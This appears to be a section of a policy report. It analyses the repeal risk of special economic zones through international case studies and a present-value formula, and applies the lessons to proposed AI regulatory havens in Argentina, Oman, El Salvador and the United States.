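- Bangladesh had approved 88 economic zones by the end of 2018. In April 2025 an interim government cancelled ten, half of them private (The Financial Express' *Bida cancels approval of 10 economic zones*).

These numbers can't be combined to estimate repeal risk, the yearly chance that a government withdraws or substantially cuts a zone's special rules. Many of India's idle zones were unfinished. China's closures were a crackdown on local officials who had seized farmland, and the ruling party had not changed. Individual cases can show how zones lose their special rules, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

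| Place | Legal basis | Political change | What investors lost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's zones | Acts of parliament | New president, 2005 | All tax and customs breaks | The zones, in name |
| Mexico's southern zones | Presidential decrees | New president, 2018 | All seven zones | The general zone law |
| Lazika, Georgia | Constitutional amendment | New government, 2012 | The whole city | Talks about a port |
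| Forest City, Malaysia | Tax and property rules | New government, 2018 | Easy residence for foreign buyers | The buildings; later, new tax breaks |
| India's zones | Act of parliament | None | Exemption from a minimum tax | Other tax and customs breaks |
| Shannon, Ireland | Acts of parliament | Many elections; EU pressure | Special tax rate | Most of the businesses |
| Poland's zones | Act of parliament and decrees | Many elections; joining the EU | Unlimited tax holidays | Capped tax relief |
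| Shenzhen, China | National legislation | New leaders, same party | Low corporate tax rate | Power to make local laws |
| Dubai's financial centre | Constitutional amendment and laws | Succession within the ruling family | Some tax relief; an arbitration institute | Its own courts and commercial law |

### Ukraine and Mexico

Viktor Yushchenko became president of Ukraine in January 2005, after mass protests overturned a rigged election. In March his prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, persuaded parliament to amend the budget to cancel every zone's tax and customs breaks. VoxUkraine's *The roots of tax evil* notes that parliament left the zones themselves in place, but without any special regime.

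The government had financial reasons. The zones and similar "priority territories" had cost it 600–800 million hryvnias in 2001, or up to about $150 million, and a World Bank loan required Ukraine to cut industrial tax benefits by at least 55%. Bryl reports in *Ukraine Tries to Apologize for Eliminating Tax Breaks for Investors* that the zones also attracted far less than the extra $18 billion of foreign investment officials had hoped for in five years.

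Investors complained that the change was abrupt and came without compensation, according to a US embassy cable on WikiLeaks (2006). Yushchenko ordered his government to devise a compensation scheme, but it had announced none by the end of 2005.

Ukraine's parliament created a 30-year zone in the port of Reni. Companies there lost their tax breaks but still had to obey the zone's restrictions (USM's *The special economic zone in the territory of the port of Reni*). Ukraine later tried again with a 15-year tax exemption in parts of the Luhansk, Donetsk and Lviv regions (Avellum's *Introduction of a special economic zone for the processing industry*). The exemption took effect in January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion.

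Mexico's president could create or abolish zones alone, by decree. Enrique Peña Nieto created seven in poor southern states in 2017 and 2018. His successor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said they had brought "no benefit at all" (Mexico News Daily's *AMLO cancels Special Economic Zones; ‘they were of no benefit’*) and repealed all seven decrees at once in November 2019 (Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se abrogan los diversos de Declaratorias*, 2019). In 2021 he announced ten zones of his own with similar benefits, so he evidently objected more to his predecessor's zones than to zones in general.

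### Lazika and Forest City

Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, announced in December 2011 that he would build Lazika, a city of half a million people, on the Black Sea coast. He wanted English law to govern business there. In June 2012 parliament amended the constitution to require a law on the city's special status, but nobody had yet drafted that law, according to Civil Georgia's *Constitutional Amendment for Planned New City Lazika Approved* (2012).

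Saakashvili's party lost the parliamentary election that October. IWPR's *Grand Designs on Hold in Georgia* (2012) quotes the new prime minister, Bidzina Ivanishvili, as saying "Building a city is absurd," though he thought a port was more realistic. Saakashvili said that 6,500 people had lost their jobs, but most of them had worked on his other projects, including seaside and ski resorts. Lazika itself had hardly any workers or investors to defend it. The plan for a port survived, and the government awarded it to a private consortium in 2016 but canceled the contract in 2020.

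Forest City in Malaysia had far more money behind it. Country Garden, a Chinese developer, planned to house 700,000 people on artificial islands near Singapore, in partnership with a company linked to the Sultan of Johor. Malaysia gave it duty-free status and tax incentives, but no separate legal system. Most early buyers were Chinese.

China restricted its citizens' purchases of foreign property in 2017, which hurt sales at Forest City before Malaysian politics did. Mahathir Mohamad became prime minister in May 2018 after criticising the project as a colony for foreigners. That August he said foreigners would not be able to buy homes there. His office then retreated, saying they could buy but would not automatically get the right to live in Malaysia.

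Later governments tried to rescue the largely empty city. In 2024 Malaysia offered some financial businesses there corporate tax rates of 5% or less. Politicians probably had reason to try because the state and the sultan had a financial interest in the city and its towers were visible, whereas Lazika's planners left later governments nothing to rescue.

### India's change without an election

India's 2005 zone law exempted developers and tenants from the minimum alternate tax, which applies to the profits a company reports in its accounts when deductions would otherwise reduce its tax bill to little or nothing. The exemption had no end date, as ministers later confirmed to parliament.

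India withdrew the zones' exemption from the minimum alternate tax (MAT) from April 2012. A tenant with 100 million rupees of reported profit and no ordinary tax to pay now owed at least 18.5 million, at the rate given in *Imposition of MAT on SEZs* (Mukherjee and Bhardwaj, 2016). The Congress party, which led the coalition that withdrew the exemption, had also led the government that promised it.

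Total investment in the zones fell from 2.03 trillion rupees in March 2011 to 2.02 trillion a year later. The new tax may have contributed to the fall. Some developers cited it when they asked to give up their zones, but they also blamed the global downturn and weak demand, according to another answer to the Parliament of India.

The commerce ministry recommended restoring the exemption, but the finance ministry refused (TaxTMI). The opposition won the 2014 election, but its finance minister, Arun Jaitley, told India's Parliament that businesses had made requests about the tax, and he kept it. Exporters had the commerce ministry's support but lost to the finance ministry, which had to find the revenue.

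### Shannon and Poland

Shannon, next to an Irish airport, is often called the first modern zone. Its low corporate tax rate ended in the 2000s, after the European Commission objected to such special rates. But Ireland had cut its national rate to 12.5%, close to the 10% that Shannon had offered, so companies had little reason to leave. UNCTAD found 170 companies there in 2019, with about 8,000 workers, although the area no longer had special taxes or regulations.

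Poland created its zones under a 1994 law and attracted investors to them, even though the decrees establishing the zones gave EU rules priority over Polish law. The government could therefore change the tax relief or even close a zone if the EU insisted (Kwiecinski, 2002, in *Special Economic Zones in Poland*).

The EU did insist, because it treats such tax relief as state aid. Poland's *Act of 2 October 2003* changed the terms before the country joined in 2004. Small companies with permits from before 2001 kept their old exemptions until the end of 2011, and medium-sized ones until the end of 2010. Large companies could receive total aid of up to 75% of their investment costs if their permit dated from before 2000, and up to 50% if it was newer. The limit for carmakers was 30%.

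Companies that accepted the new terms could also recover some of the extra tax. The government put it into a separate account for each company and could return it as a grant for new investment.

After these cuts the zones grew from about 5,000 to 20,000 hectares, according to Clifford Chance's *Foreign direct investments in Polish Special Economic Zones* (2017). The government extended their life in 2008 and 2013. In 2018 Poland made similar tax relief available across the country. The old permits expire at the end of 2026 (PAIH's *Investment incentives*), but companies making new investments can apply under the national scheme.

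### Shenzhen and Dubai

Shenzhen also lost its tax advantage. Starting in 2008, China raised the zone's 15% corporate tax rate to a national rate of 25% over five years. But Shenzhen kept the power to make local laws, which the national legislature had given it in 1992. Its experiments became less unusual as China adopted market rules elsewhere.

After 1989, some Communist Party conservatives attacked the zones as a route to capitalism. Deng Xiaoping, who had backed the zones from the start, visited Shenzhen in 1992 and largely ended the argument. Shenzhen faced serious opposition even without an election, and it survived because its patron was still powerful.

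Dubai's financial centre has its own civil and commercial law and English-language courts. The United Arab Emirates amended its constitution in 2004 to allow this, though federal criminal law still applies. The centre had about 6,900 active companies at the end of 2024.

Dubai promised those companies 50 years without tax. The UAE then introduced a 9% corporate tax in 2023, and for companies in the centre the 0% rate now covers only income that qualifies for relief. In 2021 Dubai's ruler abolished the centre's arbitration institute by decree, with immediate effect, and transferred its cases to another body. Lawyers who had written the institute into their contracts had no warning. The same ruler had helped to create the centre, so it has never faced a hostile successor.

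### Why some terms lasted

Local support seems to help zones survive. Poland's zones had attracted 448,000 jobs by 2018, and politicians of any party would have hesitated to close them. But companies in Ukraine's and India's zones could not stop governments short of revenue from withdrawing their tax breaks. Supporters may have more influence over how a government withdraws a benefit than over whether it does. Polish companies got years of notice, while Ukrainian companies got almost none.

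Consent at the start doesn't explain which zones succeeded. Ukraine's zones failed even though parliament had approved them, while Shenzhen and Dubai succeeded without a vote. Consent may still matter in a democracy when an exemption covers courts or policing, as the resistance in Honduras suggests. Investors in Poland's zones had consented in another sense, because the zone decrees warned them that EU rules might change the terms.

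The exemptions from ordinary law that have lasted, in Shenzhen and Dubai, are in places where voters can't replace the government. This may make the government's promise to a zone more durable, but the same rulers can change it without public debate. These two zones are famous because they succeeded, and a fair test would include the forgotten zones of other one-party states and monarchies.

The economist Raymond Vernon proposed another explanation, now known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't leave without losing its investment. It has lost the leverage that won it those terms, so the government can raise taxes.

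Ukraine fits this description in part, since companies had already built factories when the tax breaks disappeared. Lazika doesn't fit, because it collapsed before investors had put much money into it. The two cases suggest that a zone is vulnerable early on, when it has too few beneficiaries to defend it, and again later, when its investors can't easily leave. A company is safer when the government still needs something from it, such as the next factory or a new technology. Vernon's theory has therefore worked better for mines and oil wells than for high-tech manufacturing.

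### Do tax breaks last longer than exemptions from law?

The best comparisons are within a single country. Georgia's new government dropped Lazika but kept the country's free industrial zones, which mainly offer tax and customs relief. One of these, in Kutaisi, was under Chinese management in 2019, according to UNCTAD. Honduras also kept its ordinary zones after it abolished the charter cities. In both countries, tax relief survived a change of government, but exemption from ordinary law did not.

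Shenzhen and Dubai are counterexamples, since both kept legal powers while losing some tax relief. Finance ministries also always have a reason to oppose tax breaks, because ending them raises revenue. An exemption from law costs the treasury little, but it offends people who think everyone should live under the same courts and rules.

Exemptions from law appear more fragile where governments change through elections, but there are too few cases to say more. An exemption from AI safety rules would be narrower than Lazika's separate commercial law or Honduras's charter cities and might cause less offence, though an accident could quickly change that.

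### What repeal risk costs an investor

An investor can put a price on this uncertainty. Suppose an exemption is worth B a year, the investor's discount rate is r, and the repeal risk is h. The discount rate reflects the return the investor could earn elsewhere. After t years, the chance that the exemption still exists is e^(−ht), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) today. Adding up the yearly benefits, each multiplied by both figures, gives a present value of

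B / (r + h).

Repeal risk therefore works like a higher discount rate. If B is $100 million and r is 10%, the results are:

| Repeal risk per year | Value today | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion | 100% |
| 2% | $833 million | 82% |
| 5% | $667 million | 61% |
| 10% | $500 million | 37% |
| 20% | $333 million | 14% |

At a 10% discount rate, a 10% chance each year of losing an exemption halves its value. An exemption worth $100 million a year is then worth $500 million in total instead of $1 billion. A country where the risk is only 2% could match that $500 million with an exemption worth $60 million a year, because $60 million divided by 0.12 (the discount rate plus the risk) is also $500 million. This is one reason why well-governed tax havens do better than badly governed ones that advertise the same rate.

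The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, that repeal removes the whole benefit, and that the investor gets no compensation. In practice, the risk tends to rise sharply near elections, and governments often withdraw only part of an exemption, as Poland and India did.

### What a stability guarantee can do

A stability guarantee can take two forms. Under a freezing clause, the old rules continue to apply to the investor after the law changes. Under a balancing clause, the new rules apply, but the state must compensate the investor for the loss. In practice, a freezing clause often leads to a payment too, because a tribunal can't make a parliament pass a law. The ICSID treaty requires member states to enforce an award's financial obligations as if the award were a judgment of their own courts, but it doesn't require them to enforce an order to restore a regulation.

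In a close parallel, American regulators in the 1980s let healthy savings banks take over failing ones and promised the buyers lenient accounting rules in return. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had collapsed. In 1996, the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Winstar* that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but the ruling did not bring back the lenient rules.

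Investors who win compensation from a government can wait a long time to be paid. In 2007 Spain promised by decree to pay generous prices for solar power, then cut them when the cost soared. Foreign investors brought about 50 arbitration cases and have won more than two dozen, with awards totalling well over €1 billion. Spain has resisted paying most of these awards.

Such compensation adds less value than one might expect. Suppose a guarantee gives the investor in the earlier example a 50% chance of receiving $500 million five years after repeal. At a 10% discount rate, the guarantee is worth about $150 million on the day of repeal. With a 10% repeal risk, it raises the exemption's value today by $75 million, from $500 million to $575 million.

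The guarantee would be worth more if it made repeal less likely. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would raise the value to $667 million even without compensation. A government that expects to pay compensation has a reason to hesitate, but the next government may get the political credit for repeal and leave its successors to pay.

Guarantees are also limited in scope. In 2024 an ICSID tribunal rejected an American mining company's claim against Peru because the company's stability agreement covered the original mine but not a large new processing plant. An AI company that kept expanding its data centre could have the same problem.

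### Argentina after 2027

Argentina's 2024 large-investment scheme, which Súper RIGI would extend, guarantees approved projects 30 years of stable rules on taxes, customs duties and foreign currency, and lets investors take disputes to international arbitration. A new AI safety law would probably fall outside that guarantee, and Milei's promise not to regulate AI does not bind his successor.

The scheme's guarantee is meant to last through seven more presidential terms. The next presidential election is in October 2027, and Milei may run again. His Peronist opponents have mostly opposed the scheme, which passed the Senate in 2024 only after the vice-president broke a 36–36 tie.

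The scheme may still last. Several mining and energy provinces want the projects, and Raúl Jalil, the Peronist governor of Catamarca, has been friendly to the scheme. In ABC News, Rubén Etcheverry, an official in gas-rich Neuquén, welcomed investors looking for energy. The rule requiring data centres to buy a minimum share from local suppliers would give more Argentines a reason to defend the tax cut. But data centres employ few people, so they could have less local support than Poland's factories.

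Argentina's past will worry investors. During its 2001–2002 economic crisis, it broke its promise to let utility companies charge prices linked to the dollar. Investors brought more than 40 ICSID claims over the crisis, and in 2013 Argentina settled five of them at a discount, paying in bonds.

For a data centre with $100 million of taxable profit, the proposed tax cut would save $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the cut is worth about $95 million over 30 years if repeal is impossible, and about $50 million if the risk of repeal is 10% a year. The election will resolve much of the uncertainty. A data centre approved in early 2027 would probably earn its first taxable profit in 2029 or later, so a company could wait for the result and lose only some time. This may help explain why few of the many technology companies that have visited Milei have made firm commitments.

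### Oman and El Salvador

Oman's AI zone depends on a royal decree, which the sultan can amend or withdraw by issuing another. Mexico's zones show how fragile a decree can be, but Mexico's new president had campaigned against his predecessor. Sultan Haitham bin Tarik succeeded his cousin in 2020 without a public contest, and he has since named his son as heir. An abrupt reversal after a succession therefore seems less likely in Oman than it was in Mexico.

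The terms could still change gradually. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in 2028, which would have seemed unlikely a decade ago. For tenants in the AI zone, the sultan's need for revenue is a greater risk than a change of ruler.

El Salvador's liability shield is an act of its legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls. In 2025 the party removed the limit on presidential terms, so a change of government may be far off. But Bukele has already reversed one haven policy. He made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021. In January 2025 he dropped the requirement that businesses accept it, to secure a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund. A lender could demand changes to an AI law too, as the World Bank did with Ukraine's tax breaks.

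### American schemes

American special zones currently depend on one administration's interest. *Donald Trump's 'Freedom Cities' Aren't Working Out* (Schroer, 2026) reports that the fact-checking site PolitiFact found President Trump had not used the term "Freedom Cities" since his 2023 campaign. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If he created the cities by executive order, his successor could cancel them as quickly as López Obrador cancelled Mexico's zones. Trump himself replaced President Biden's order on data centres after only about six months.

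A zone that Congress created would be harder to abolish, because repealing it would take another act. Contracts can also outlast an administration. A company with a signed lease on federal land could probably keep its site or claim damages, even if the next president disliked the policy. But the lease would not protect it from a new federal AI safety law that applied everywhere. A finished building and a grid connection would give an AI developer more lasting protection than an exemption would.

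### After a serious accident

An accident could end an exemption without any change of government. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after the fatal crash in Tempe, although he had invited the company himself.

Germany's reaction to the Fukushima nuclear disaster was similar. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. After the accident in Japan the following March, the same government shut eight of its 17 reactors and set a date for closing the rest. The energy companies sued, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion, but it did not restore the extension.

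An AI haven would likewise be exposed to accidents in other countries. Suppose ordinary politics creates a 5% risk of repeal each year, and there is also a 5% chance each year of a serious accident somewhere that would make repeal certain. The combined risk is about 10%, and the value of the exemption in the earlier example falls from $667 million to $500 million. Using several havens would not protect a company, because one accident might lead all of them to change their rules at once.

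A stability guarantee would also be weaker after an accident. Arbitration tribunals often accept that a state may protect public health and safety without compensating investors, if it acts in good faith and treats them equally. In 2016 an ICSID tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's strict rules on cigarette packets. A specific promise not to change the rules would strengthen an AI company's case, but a government could argue that nobody expected it to tolerate a disaster.

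### The short life of AI hardware

AI chips lose much of their value within about five years as better ones appear, so a repeal in year 12 matters less to an investor that expects to replace its chips. Over five years, an exemption worth $100 million a year has a present value of about $393 million with no risk of repeal and $316 million with a 10% annual risk. That risk reduces the value of the five-year exemption by about a fifth, but it would halve the value of an exemption with no end date.

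Short-lived chips also weaken Vernon's obsolescing bargain. A mining company can't move its mine, but an AI company has to decide every few years whether to buy its next chips for the same site. A government that wants the next purchase has a reason to keep its word. The company may be able to ship the old chips elsewhere, and a lab can copy a finished model to another country within hours.

Power stations, substations and buildings are different, because they last for decades and can't be moved. In Patagonia, where a developer might have to build its own power supply, they could be a large share of the cost. A lab renting the data centre could leave when its contract ended, but the company that built the power station would have to find another customer.
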